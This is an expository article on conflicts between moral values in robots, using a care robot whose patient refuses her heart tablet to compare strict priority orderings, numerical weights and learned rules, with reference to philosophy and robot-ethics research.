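# Conflicts between moral values in robots: when one consistent ordering exists and when it fails

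## What it means for a robot's values to conflict

In robot ethics, a value conflict occurs when no action available to a robot respects all the moral values it is meant to respect. "Robot" here means any artificial agent that chooses actions, with or without a body. Value conflicts occur in ordinary care and household work, and designers can settle them by, for example, ranking the robot's values or giving each a numerical weight. But an answer that seems right in one situation may be inconsistent with the answers that seem right in others.

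### A patient who refuses her medicine

A care robot in an elderly woman's home reminds her every evening to take a heart tablet. One evening she refuses it and asks the robot not to tell her family.

The woman's request for secrecy adds privacy to a standard test problem, the "Medication Dilemma". *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates this dilemma, which comes from earlier work by Anderson and colleagues. A robot detects that a resident has not taken a medicine. It can report this at once to an off-site care worker, or it can offer another reminder and leave the choice to the resident. The conflict in that version is between well-being and autonomy.

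A value is something the designers want the robot to protect or promote. This robot has three: safety (she comes to no harm from the missed dose), autonomy (her decisions about her own treatment stand) and privacy (information about her goes only where she allows). *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), which concerns a robot that fetches things in an elderly care home, names the same three as the values at risk when someone asks for medication, a wallet or a resident's medical records. Privacy is the least clearly defined of the three. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) divides it into control over personal data, respect for the norms of places such as bedrooms, and the right to refuse, pause or mute a device. The right to refuse a device overlaps heavily with autonomy, so designers have to decide where to draw the line between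 the two values. In the heart tablet case, privacy means control over personal data.

An option is an action or plan open to the robot in a given situation. Suppose it has these four:

| Option | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet: accept the refusal and tell nobody | no | yes | yes |
| Tell the family: her daughter comes to watch for symptoms, and the woman still decides about the tablet | yes | yes | no |
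| Press her: switch off the television until she takes the tablet, and tell nobody | yes | no | yes |
| Tell a neighbour, who cannot help | no | yes | no |

Some of these entries are debatable. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), some caregivers thought that storing patients' data made patients safer, while others thought it meant more surveillance and less privacy. The table also leaves out anything that happens after that evening. Blake (2020), writing on care robots in the *Temple Law Review*, points out that patients who cannot trust their providers with secrets may mislead them or avoid care altogether. A woman whose robot has told her family once may hide her next tablet in a napkin, in which case the "yes" under safety would be too generous.

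No row has a "yes" in every column, so this is a value conflict. If a second reminder an hour later worked, there would be no conflict. Designers partly control this because they decide which options exist. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), for example, compares support that waits for the user's confirmation, support that acts but lets the user undo the action, and support that acts fully automatically. A better option is preferable to a trade-off, but when none is available, the robot has to choose.

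Telling the neighbour is worse for privacy than keeping quiet, and equally good for safety and autonomy. This makes it a dominated option, meaning that another option is better on at least one value and at least as good on the rest. The robot can rule it out without deciding which values matter most. None of the remaining three options dominates another.

A dilemma is a value conflict put as a choice between options, such as "keep quiet or tell the family?", and a verdict is the answer that designers, users or the robot give. All the groups in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) agreed that a robot may try to motivate a resident who refuses a therapy session but must leave the final decision to the resident. This verdict puts autonomy above care. For a case in which staff might not be able to find a resident, one participant's verdict was that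 "safety comes first".

### Values, options and sets of values

Inferring a ranking of values from verdicts like these is less reliable than it looks, and so is inferring from that ranking what the robot should do.

An ordering ranks any two items relative to each other, without contradiction. It is transitive, so if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. The items can be values (safety, autonomy, privacy), options (keep quiet, tell the family, press her), or sets of satisfied values, such as {autonomy, privacy}, which the robot satisfies by keeping quiet.

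Suppose the designers rank safety first, autonomy second and privacy third. To rank the options too, they need some further assumptions. Two mild ones are that satisfying an extra value always improves an option, and that a value which two options both satisfy does not affect which is better. Telling the family then beats pressing her, because both satisfy safety and autonomy ranks above privacy. Pressing her beats keeping quiet, because both satisfy privacy and safety ranks above autonomy.

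Now suppose that the family is abroad and the woman does not care about the television. The only help left is an ambulance crew, who would let themselves in, treat her against her will and telephone the family afterwards. Calling them satisfies only safety, while keeping quiet satisfies both autonomy and privacy. The ranking of values does not settle this choice, because it does not determine whether the top value outweighs the two lower ones together. Three values form eight sets, counting the empty one, and those sets form 28 pairs. The ranking, the two assumptions and transitivity settle the other 27 pairs, but not {safety} against {autonomy, privacy}. A strict priority ordering would settle it in favour of safety, while weights could settle it either way.

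The gap is wider when options satisfy values to different degrees, as real options do, than when every entry is a plain yes or no. A missed vitamin pill and a missed dose of insulin both count against safety, but ranking safety above privacy doesn't commit designers to having the robot betray a confidence over a vitamin. The philosopher W. D. Ross made the general point in 1930, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* recounts. Preventing harm often matters more than keeping a promise, but the promise should win when it is very important and the harm is mild.

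Researchers also infer a ranking of values from choices between options. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 synthetic household scenes and asked ten vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) to pick the robot's next action from a list. They did not use a physical robot. In one scene, there is water on a hallway floor and a woman is leaning against the wall, crying, so the robot can clean up or comfort her. Han and colleagues labelled each action with the value it prioritises, and counted every pick as a win for that value's category over the categories of the actions not picked. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each category one score based on its wins and losses. Safety and accommodating people's routines scored high for most models, and privacy scored low.

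This is useful as a description of tendencies. But a model's choice to mop applies to that puddle and that woman, and we can't infer from it whether the model would mop a smaller puddle. Each category also gets a single number, so the categories can be ranked whatever the model picked. The ranking is therefore no evidence that the picks fit a consistent ordering.

### Conflicts with a best answer, and genuine dilemmas

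Philosophers have mostly argued about a different question, whether some conflicts have no right answer. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks about a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. The man ought to return the weapon, but he also ought to protect people from harm. Nearly everyone agrees that protecting people matters more, and he can return the weapon later. Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case. A student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 wanted to join the fight, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. Fighting and staying with her both seemed to be duties, and it is much less clear that either overrides the other.

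A genuine dilemma is a conflict in which every option is wrong. The agent ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Sartre's case may be a genuine dilemma, but Plato's is not.

Authors use the word "dilemma" differently. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), say a true dilemma arises whenever two or more prima facie duties (duties that hold unless a weightier one defeats them) conflict. Their example is a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. They expect such cases to have answers. If the doctor has told the robot to call her when the patient starts drinking heavily, the robot should call her and not pour. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, a chapter on the psychology of such choices, call a dilemma "genuine" when every option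 has a strong moral reason against it and it is appropriate to feel torn, even if one option is clearly right. They call a dilemma "ultimate" when every option is wrong.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for genuine dilemmas in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), where he compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Someone who discovers that one of two conflicting beliefs is false drops it. A desire that someone decides not to act on can persist as regret, and Williams thought that an overridden "ought" is more like the desire. The student will feel guilty whichever choice he makes, and we would think less of him if he did not. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, then he does wrong either way.

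McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, is among those who reply that the argument assumes its conclusion when it says the student should feel guilt. Everybody grants that the student should feel bad, but the feeling could be regret, which does not require having done wrong. An army medic who amputates a leg without enough anaesthetic regrets the pain but has done nothing wrong. Insisting on guilt rather than regret already assumes that both options were wrong. Fives (2024) finds a gap at an earlier step, since Williams has not explained why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. The objection seems right, at least against the argument from feelings taken alone.

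Opponents also argue from the logic of "ought". Say the robot ought to tell the family and ought to keep the secret.

1. If it ought to do each of two things, it ought to do both (Williams called this agglomeration).
2. If it ought to do both, it can do both.
3. It cannot do both.

These cannot all be true, so at least one must be rejected. Opponents deny that there are genuine dilemmas. Williams gave up agglomeration instead. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen accepts Williams's picture of moral conflict but thinks he gave up too much. A robot that ought to charge its battery and ought to sort the tablets presumably ought to do both. Beirlaen would keep agglomeration on the condition that "ought" implies "can".

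Alan Donagan gave people who deny that moral dilemmas exist another argument. He held that moral rules are absolute and that their apparent exceptions are tacit conditions within the rules. For example, "keep the patient's secrets" would become "keep the patient's secrets unless silence endangers her life", which removes one source of conflict. This approach is attractive for software, but someone has to write the conditions and will probably discover missing ones only as conflicts occur. Donagan accepted that agents can create dilemmas for themselves by doing wrong, such as by making two promises they know to be incompatible. A company creates this kind of dilemma for its robot if it promises a patient confidentiality and also promises her family a nightly report.

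Some of the practical consequences are the same on either view. Ross thought that a person who rightly breaks a small promise in order to help someone should still make it up to the person they made it to. A robot that rightly tells the family could likewise owe the woman an explanation the next morning.

### Consistent rules and verdicts that do not fit together

A robot can run into conflicts without having contradictory rules, as Ruth Barcan Marcus's "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) helps to show. Marcus defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which agents can obey all of them in all circumstances. The care robot's rules (prevent harm from missed medicine, accept refusals, keep secrets) meet this definition because there is a possible world in which the woman never refuses a tablet she needs. Marcus still held that dilemmas are real and that guilt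 remains appropriate, according to the summary on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers.

The test is very weak. The rules "tell the family about every missed dose" and "never tell the family anything about her medicine" pass it together, since in some possible world she never misses a dose. If the first rule is instead "tell the family every evening whether she took her tablet", the pair fails, because the two rules clash every evening in any world where both apply. Passing the test is also little help to a robot in the actual world, where patients do refuse their tablets.

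A robot with consistent rules can still give verdicts that cannot be combined into one consistent ranking. Suppose the woman refuses the same tablet on three evenings, with the same risk each time, and the robot has only two options each evening. On Monday the television is broken, and the designers would have the robot tell the family rather than keep quiet, because her heart matters more than the secret. On Tuesday the telephone is down, and they would have it keep quiet rather than press her, because a robot should not punish an adult for a refusal. On Wednesday the care service requires the robot to act on a missed dose, and the designers would have it press her rather than tell the family, because secrecy was the one thing she asked for and an evening without television is a small loss.

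Each verdict is defensible by itself, but together they form a cycle. The designers prefer telling the family to keeping quiet, keeping quiet to pressing her, and pressing her to telling the family. These verdicts are not transitive, so no ordering of the three options is consistent with all of them. On Thursday everything works and all three options are open, but whichever one the robot takes, the designers have already judged another to be better.

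This cycle can occur without any genuine dilemmas, since each evening may have had a perfectly good answer. A robot could also face genuine dilemmas every night and still give consistently ordered verdicts, if it always picked the lesser wrong by the same standard. Designers could therefore settle the dispute between Williams and Donagan without learning whether a single ordering of options, or a single set of weights on values, reproduces all of their robot's verdicts, or whether it would still do so after they add another value.

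## Ranking values by strict priority

Designers can rule out cycles like the one over the heart tablet by ranking the robot's values once and applying that ranking every evening. In a priority ordering, a lower value counts only when the options tie on every higher one. This is called a "lexicographic" ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

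The robot applies the rule in four steps:

1. Take the top-ranked value.
2. Keep the options that do best on it and discard the rest.
3. If one option is left, choose it. If several are left, move down to the next value and go back to step 2.
4. If several options remain after the last value, report a tie.

Suppose the robot uses the earlier ranking of safety, then autonomy, then privacy, and all four options from the first evening are open. Keeping quiet and telling the neighbour both fail on safety, so the robot discards them. Pressing her fails on autonomy, which leaves telling the family, so the robot never has to consider privacy. It would also call the ambulance crew if they were the only help left, because safety alone would settle that choice.

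The rule always produces an ordering of the options if each value, taken alone, ranks them consistently, ties included. Any two options either tie on every value or have a highest-priority value on which they differ, so the rule can compare any pair. If the rule ranks A above B and B above C, then all three tie on every value above the first one on which either pair differs. On that value, A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, with at least one strict improvement, so the rule also ranks A above C.

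The designers' verdicts from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday therefore cannot all come from this rule. Monday's verdict requires ranking safety above privacy, Tuesday's requires autonomy above safety, and Wednesday's requires privacy above autonomy. Any ranking contradicts at least one of these verdicts, and the ranking above contradicts two. The proof guarantees only consistency. A robot that switched off her television because it ranked privacy first and safety second would be just as consistent.

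### From Asimov's laws to planning software

The best-known priority ordering for robots comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround", which sets out three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second.

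The "unless" clauses make this a ranking, but the robot in Asimov's story treats the laws more like weights. Its owners casually tell it to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury, and its makers have given it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It circles the pool at the distance where its drive to obey and its drive to protect itself balance. Under a strict priority, it would have obeyed the order at every distance.

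*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with all three laws in 2018. They tested it in situations where its goals conflicted with the laws. Every few seconds, a simulator called a "consequence engine" used a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict the results of the planned action. If it predicted that the action would violate a law, it interrupted the plan and set new goals.

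In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), Grandi, Lorini and colleagues extended the priority rule from single actions to whole plans. They write each value as a statement about everything that happens during a plan, such as "the robot never does anything dangerous", and sort the values into priority levels. Levels are needed because satisfying as many values as possible can give absurd results. If a robot can obey only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", counting satisfied values would rank the two choices equally.

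One example is a robot that carries blood around a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, or it can sound an air horn. Its top value is never to be dangerous, the next is never to be annoying, and its own goals (arriving, and arriving without delay) come last. In an ordinary corridor, both plans are safe but the horn annoys people, so the robot asks and arrives late. For an urgent delivery, its designers can rank its goals above avoiding annoyance, so it sounds the horn. Near an operating theatre, the horn is dangerous, so the robot asks, however urgent the delivery.

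Grandi and colleagues offer two ways to compare plans when a level holds several values. The first counts the values each plan satisfies. Under the second, a plan ranks higher at that level only if it satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more. Suppose autonomy and privacy share a level below safety, and telling the family satisfies one of them while pressing her satisfies the other. Counting gives a tie, so the plans can be compared at the next level. Under the second method the two plans cannot be compared, even by looking at lower levels, so this method does not always produce an ordering.

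Comparing two given plans is fast, but finding out whether a better plan exists is much harder. Grandi and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Detecting whether the values conflict is just as hard. Grandi and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is less suited to values that plans can satisfy to varying degrees.

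### Learning a ranking, and computing with one

A robot can fail to follow its designer's ranking even when the ranking is consistent. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MoralityGym*, a benchmark of 98 tasks based on the trolley problem from philosophy. The agents learn by trial and error in small simulated grid worlds. In one task, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can flip a switch to divert the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five.

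Rosen and colleagues call a strict ranking of moral norms a "morality chain". If "do not personally harm anyone" ranks above "minimise deaths", the agent should flip the switch, because it then pushes no one and three people die instead of five. If the ranking is reversed, the agent should push, because that leads to the fewest deaths. The score runs from 0 to 1 and approximates the strict priority by weighting the two norms 200 to 1 in this example.

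Across the 14 combinations of chain and scenario in the main results, the best agent was always one whose training reward included a penalty for breaking norms, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996. An agent trained only to finish its task did worse than an agent moving at random in 12 of the 14, which is unsurprising because its training left out the norms. Even training that includes the ranking can fail to teach it. A third agent, trained to finish its task while keeping its moral violations under a limit, did worse than random in 13 of the 14.

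The random agent scored 0.955 on one task in which the top norm was not to harm people personally, probably because an agent moving at random rarely pushes anyone. A high score on that task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the ranking.

A designer can avoid the learning problem by writing the ranking in ordinary code. Drechsler and Plump (2026) do this in *Formal Raising* with a short C program. Its table gives protection of life priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The numbers only mark the order, so life is not twice as important as truthfulness. For each possible action, the program takes a yes or no for whether the action violates each value, then compares the actions from the highest priority down.

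Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. The true answer endangers a life and a false one violates truthfulness, so a program that ranks life above truthfulness lies. Donagan's approach would build an exception for such cases into the rules. The ranking has the advantage of producing exceptions without anyone writing them, including ones the designers never thought of.

Strict priority can also produce results that designers might not want. Drechsler and Plump let designers mark a rule, such as non-discrimination, as "hard". The program checks hard rules before anything else, which in effect places them above protection of life. If one action saved a life by discriminating and another treated everyone equally but endangered that life, the program would choose the second. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the hard rule only with a case where following it causes a minor inconvenience,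 and there the result looks much better.

The program's decision also depends on whoever supplies the yes-or-no answers. If that person classifies a missed heart tablet as a danger to life, the care robot tells the family. If they classify it as neither a danger to life nor a serious harm, privacy takes priority and the robot doesn't tell the family. Drechsler and Plump accept that a correct program can make a bad decision when the description of the situation is wrong.

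When two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that the case is "underdetermined". Someone can then consult a human, add a property or choose on non-ethical grounds. Drechsler and Plump object to breaking such ties silently because doing so would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

### Two robots heading for one hole

Ties at the top of a ranking also occur in practice. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that could put itself at risk to keep another robot out of a "hole", a marked-off area that existed only in software. The other robots stood in for humans. They could not detect the hole, but they swerved if something got in their way, so the rescuer could save one by driving into its path.

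The rescuer robot simulated its possible actions and gave each outcome a danger score. In Winfield and colleagues' example, 0 is safe, 4 is a slow collision and 10 is a fall into the hole. If the robot turns left or stands still, it scores 0 but the human scores 10. If it drives straight on, both score 10. If it turns right, it collides with the human and both score 4. The robot compares the human's scores first, so it turns right. It considers its own danger only if every action leaves the human equally safe.

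This is a priority ordering of two values, the human's safety and the robot's own. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) points out that the collision is "against the rules" but avoids a greater harm. Asimov's First Law forbids both injuring people and letting them come to harm, and here the two prohibitions conflict. The robot can choose between them because it measures both as danger to the same person.

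With one stand-in, the rescue succeeded every time. The experimenters then added a second, placed so that the rescue robot would detect both at about the same time. They deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. Winfield reports on his blog that in 33 runs the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (42%), although there was time to save one. It would start towards one stand-in, detect the other, change course, and reach neither.

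Ranking safety above or below autonomy or privacy would not have helped, because only safety was at stake and both rescues served it equally. Designers could split safety into "the safety of the first person" and "the safety of the second" and rank those, but they would then be ranking people. A coin toss would have been better, provided the robot stuck to the result, since part of the trouble was that it reconsidered every half second and kept no record of its last decision. Reporting a tie to a human, as in *Formal Raising*, makes sense at the bedside but doesn't help a robot with a few seconds to act.

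### Written rules for robots run by language models

A robot controlled by a language model can take rules written in plain English. Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a list of such rules a robot constitution and describes a way to generate constitutions automatically from real-world data. It also introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of synthetic scenarios for testing them. The main measure is the alignment rate, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) defines as the share of a model's decisions that are compatible with the constitution's rules. The alignment rate was 84.3% with the best generated constitution, higher than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

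The method deals with troublesome rules largely by rewording them. According to the project page, *Generating Robot Constitutions*, an automatic amending process adds nuance to the written rules, which can bring a robot's behaviour closer to what people prefer. This approach is closer to Donagan's tacit conditions than to Asimov's ranking. If two amended rules still clash and the constitution does not rank them, the language model has to choose between them when it applies them, and it may choose differently in the next case.

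The alignment rate cannot show whether it does, because each decision is scored separately. Three decisions that form a cycle could all count as correct, just as each of the designers' three evenings looked defensible.

A written ranking can also cause trouble. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) gives Google's Gemini model a robot constitution and questions it about the predicaments of fictional machines. One of them is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is responsible for the mission and the crew's safety but "above all" for keeping the mission's objectives secret from the crew. Read strictly, this wording ranks secrecy above the crew's lives. The benchmark tests only answers to questions, so it gives no direct evidence of how a robot would act.

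Later versions of ASIMOV mostly test other skills. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, found that models judged physical safety differently when given text than when given images and video, and had trouble staying within a particular robot's physical limits. Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026, which covers how a robot's reasoning model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. These skills matter for a priority rule too, because a robot that ranks safety first will still choose the less safe option if it misjudges which one is safer.

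### Tiny gains in safety

So far, most of the options have simply satisfied or violated each value. Strict priority looks much worse once safety comes in degrees. Suppose the robot has these three options on a quiet evening, all equally good for privacy:

| Option | Risk of harm tonight | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the television until she takes the tablet | 1.0% | least |
| Remind her every ten minutes | 1.6% | more |
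| Accept the refusal | 2.2% | most |

Under strict priority, the robot chooses the television, and it would still do so if the risks were 1.0000%, 1.0001% and 1.0002%, however large the loss of autonomy. Autonomy would hardly ever affect the choice, because finely measured risks are almost never exactly equal. The robot can only estimate the risks, so its choice may depend on an error in the fourth decimal place.

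Ignoring small differences in safety can also produce a cycle. Suppose the designers treat two options as tied on safety when their risks differ by less than one percentage point, and then choose the option that better respects her autonomy. Reminders beat switching off the television, because they are only 0.6 points riskier and respect her autonomy more. Accepting the refusal beats reminders for the same reason. But accepting the refusal is 1.2 points riskier than switching off the television, which is over the threshold, so switching off the television beats accepting the refusal. This time the cycle comes from a single rule that the designers applied correctly. A robot that kept replacing its current plan with a better one could switch among these three options indefinitely.

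The earlier proof does not apply here because it assumed that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. A threshold can violate this assumption, since several differences that are each too small to count can add up to one that does. This causes no problem when there are only two options, so designers who test their robot on pairs may never notice it.

The designers avoid the cycle by dividing risk into coarse, fixed bands and treating everything within a band as equally safe. If two options are each in the same band as a third, they are in the same band as each other, so ties are consistent and the proof works again. The yes-or-no violations in *Formal Raising* are the simplest case, with only two bands.

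The drawback is that the robot's choice depends heavily on where the edges of the bands are set. With an edge at 1.5%, only switching off the television counts as safe, so the robot does that. With an edge at 2%, reminders also count as safe, and the robot chooses them because they better respect autonomy. With an edge at 2.5%, all three options are safe and the robot accepts the refusal. Near an edge the original objection returns, because a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point can again outweigh any amount of autonomy. Within a band, even large differences are ignored. An action that endangers one person is treated the same as an action that endangers fifty, because each receives a single "yes" for endangering life.

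Small risks also accumulate. If the robot accepts a refusal every evening for 30 evenings, at an independent 2.2% risk each time, the chance of at least one harm is about 49%. Switching off the television every evening would reduce it to 26%. A robot that treated the two options as equally safe each night would ignore a difference of 23 percentage points over the month. Designers can reduce this problem by applying the bands to plans for the whole month, if the robot can predict that far ahead.

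### Small risks to the top value

Risk creates a further problem when the top value protects one person and a lower value protects another. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tests a case in which a diabetic man, Hal, has lost his insulin. A new supply will arrive in 200 minutes. For every ten minutes he goes without insulin, he has a 60% chance of dying. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have her permission to take it. If he takes it, she has a 10% chance of dying for every ten minutes she goes without insulin.

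If Carla's life ranks strictly above Hal's, he must stay at home. On these numbers, his chance of surviving the wait is about one in 90 million. Some people may accept this because Carla's risk here is substantial, but under strict priority Hal would have to stay even if her risk were one in a billion. If Hal's life ranks first, any chance of saving him justifies any risk to her.

Kolker and colleagues' own method builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of "hypothetical retrospection". The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was a mistake given what was known at the time. The computer version counts an objection to an outcome only if another plan could have led to something better and also looked like the better choice beforehand. For each plan, the program multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of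 objections to that outcome and adds up the results. It then picks the plan with the lowest total.

For example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, nobody can validly object that the company should have made the beauty product, because research was the better choice given the odds. Making the beauty product is open to a valid objection whatever happens. Research therefore scores 0 and the beauty product scores 1.

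When Hal's and Carla's lives had equal rank, the program had Hal take the insulin, with a score of 0.109. The score is above zero because he may die even after taking it, having put Carla at risk for nothing. Adding a rule against stealing, also at equal rank, raised the score to 0.237 but did not change the choice. These verdicts seem reasonable, but retrospection does not soften a strict ranking when designers impose one, so it is more a replacement for strict priority than a defence of it. When Kolker and colleagues put Carla's life strictly first, the program kept Hal at home. When they put Hal's life first, it had him take the insulin with a score of 0, because the risk to Carla no longer counted against the plan.

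The replacement also has drawbacks. The number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their current algorithm only for small problems. The insulin case took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but it had only 286 combinations of situation and time. A plan's score also depends on which other plans are available, because every objection comes from comparing the plan with one of them. When several moral considerations have equal rank, adding a new plan can reverse the order of two existing plans.

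## Giving values weights

Weights let a robot give up a little safety for a lot of autonomy, which strict priority never allows. The designers choose a number for each value. The robot multiplies the amount of each value that an option provides by that value's weight, and adds up the results:

score = S × safety + A × autonomy + P × privacy

S, A and P are the weights, and the robot takes the option with the highest score. The amounts need units, so in the heart tablet example one unit of safety is one percentage point less risk of harm tonight, one unit of autonomy is one fewer of the woman's decisions overridden, and one unit of privacy is one fewer person told.

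On the quiet evening described earlier, the risks were 1.0% with the television off, 1.6% with constant reminders and 2.2% if the robot accepted the refusal. Suppose these options override two, one and none of her decisions. With S = 3 and A = 2, they score −7.0, −6.8 and −6.6, so the robot accepts the refusal. With S = 4, they score −8.0, −8.4 and −8.8, so it switches off the television. If the risks differed only in the fourth decimal place, the robot would accept the refusal with either set of weights.

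Every option gets a single number, so the scores always order the options, sometimes with ties. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so doubling all three doesn't change the order. The method assumes that one scale can measure harms as different as a revealed secret and a heart attack, which some philosophers doubt.

### Three verdicts that no weights fit

Most people find it easier to judge a case than to say how many secrets a percentage point of risk is worth. Designers can therefore start from verdicts and work back to the weights. If they choose one option over another, the chosen option must score higher, so the weighted sum of the differences between the two must be positive. Each verdict is thus a linear inequality on the weights. Here are three, with each triple giving the chosen option minus the rejected one:

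| Verdict | (safety, autonomy, privacy) | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Override two more decisions to cut the risk by one point | (1, −2, 0) | S > 2A |
| Tell two more people to avoid overriding one decision | (0, 1, −2) | A > 2P |
| Accept one more point of risk to avoid telling three people | (−1, 0, 3) | 3P > S |

For any two of these verdicts, some positive weights fit both. In the order S, A, P, the weights 9, 3, 1 fit the first and second verdicts; 4, 1, 2 fit the first and third; and 1, 3, 1 fit the second and third. No positive weights fit all three, because the first two together require S to be more than 4P and the third requires S to be less than 3P.

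Adding up the triples gives the same answer. The first plus twice the second plus the third is (0, 0, −1). Designers could start with one plan and make four swaps, each of a kind they have approved, and end up with a plan that the original dominates, because the risk and the number of overridden decisions would be the same but one more person would know the woman's secret.

These verdicts need not form a cycle, since they could involve six different options on three different evenings. The conflict arises because weights make the same trade equally good everywhere. Designers might reject that assumption, for example because telling a fourth person matters less than telling the first. A cycle also rules out weights. For example, the verdicts from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday have the differences (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), which add up to zero.

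A small change to one verdict can make all three fit a set of weights. If the designers would accept the extra point of risk only to avoid telling five people, the third triple becomes (−1, 0, 5), and weights of 4.5, 2.1 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. So do weights of 4.9, 2.4 and 1, or 4.1, 2.02 and 1. But these last two sets give different answers on whether the robot should tell nine people in order to cut the risk by two points, so designers who use the first weights they find will decide cases like this without having considered them.

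### A test for any list of verdicts

Adding up triples works as a test for any finite list of verdicts and any number of values. The mathematics comes from Paul Gordan's theorem of 1873 and Gyula Farkas's lemma of 1902. Mathematicians call such results theorems of the alternative, because exactly one of two statements is true. In this case the two statements are:

1. Some set of positive weights agrees with every verdict.
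2. Some set of multipliers, none negative and not all zero, combines the verdicts into a total with no positive entry.

The multipliers 1, 2 and 1 above are an example. The two statements can't both be true. If positive weights agree with every verdict, each verdict has a positive weighted sum, and so does any such combination of verdicts. But with positive weights, a total with no positive entry can't have a positive weighted sum.

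It is harder to show that one of the statements always holds. We can represent each verdict as an arrow from the origin, and add one arrow along each axis for the requirement that every weight be positive. Suitable weights exist exactly when all the arrows lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. If no such plane exists, some combination of the arrows leads back to the origin.

The weights must be positive, because weights of −3.5, −1.9 and −1 satisfy all three original inequalities. A robot using them would make the choices its designers want in those three dilemmas, but would otherwise prefer to endanger the woman, overrule her and disclose her secrets.

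Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can determine whether suitable weights exist. It searches for weights that satisfy every verdict by as wide a margin as possible. If the widest possible margin is positive, the weights fit all the verdicts. If not, the same calculation produces multipliers that prove no weights do. The calculation is fast even for thousands of verdicts, although the chance of finding weights falls as verdicts are added. The multipliers also help designers find which verdicts to reconsider, since a conflict can always be traced to a group of verdicts no larger than the number of values.

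### Rules learned from ethicists' cases

Some of the best-known work on inferring a rule from verdicts rejected weights. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe MedEthEx, a program that advises health-care workers when a patient refuses treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each option scores from −2 to +2 on each duty. The program learned from four cases, shown here with the difference between the right and the wrong option:

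| What the patient refuses, and why | Right answer | (harm, benefit, autonomy) |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a deadly infection, for long-held religious reasons | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| A medicine that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy that would add some months of life, because he denies he has cancer | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

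MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every right answer and no wrong one. Each rule is a list of alternatives, and each alternative sets a minimum difference for each duty. The rule it learned is, in effect, to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Four cases were enough to produce a rule that covers all 18 possible cases of this dilemma.

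Anderson and colleagues chose this method partly because they thought linear weights could not capture how the duties relate. The test above confirms this for their numbers. Twice the first case plus three times the third gives (−2, −2, 0), so no positive weights fit. Allowing negative weights doesn't help, because the four cases add up to zero when multiplied by 2, 2, 4 and 1.

But the failure depends on the scale. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 for autonomy, and accepting a less than fully autonomous one scores +1. If the first scored +6 instead, weights of 11, 6 and 10 would reproduce all 18 answers. The original scores mark degrees such as "some harm" and "severe harm", and there is no evident reason to think severe harm is exactly twice as bad. So the ethicists' verdicts rule out weights only when the degrees are numbered in a particular way. However, choosing +6 because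 it reproduces the verdicts comes close to fitting the scale to the desired result.

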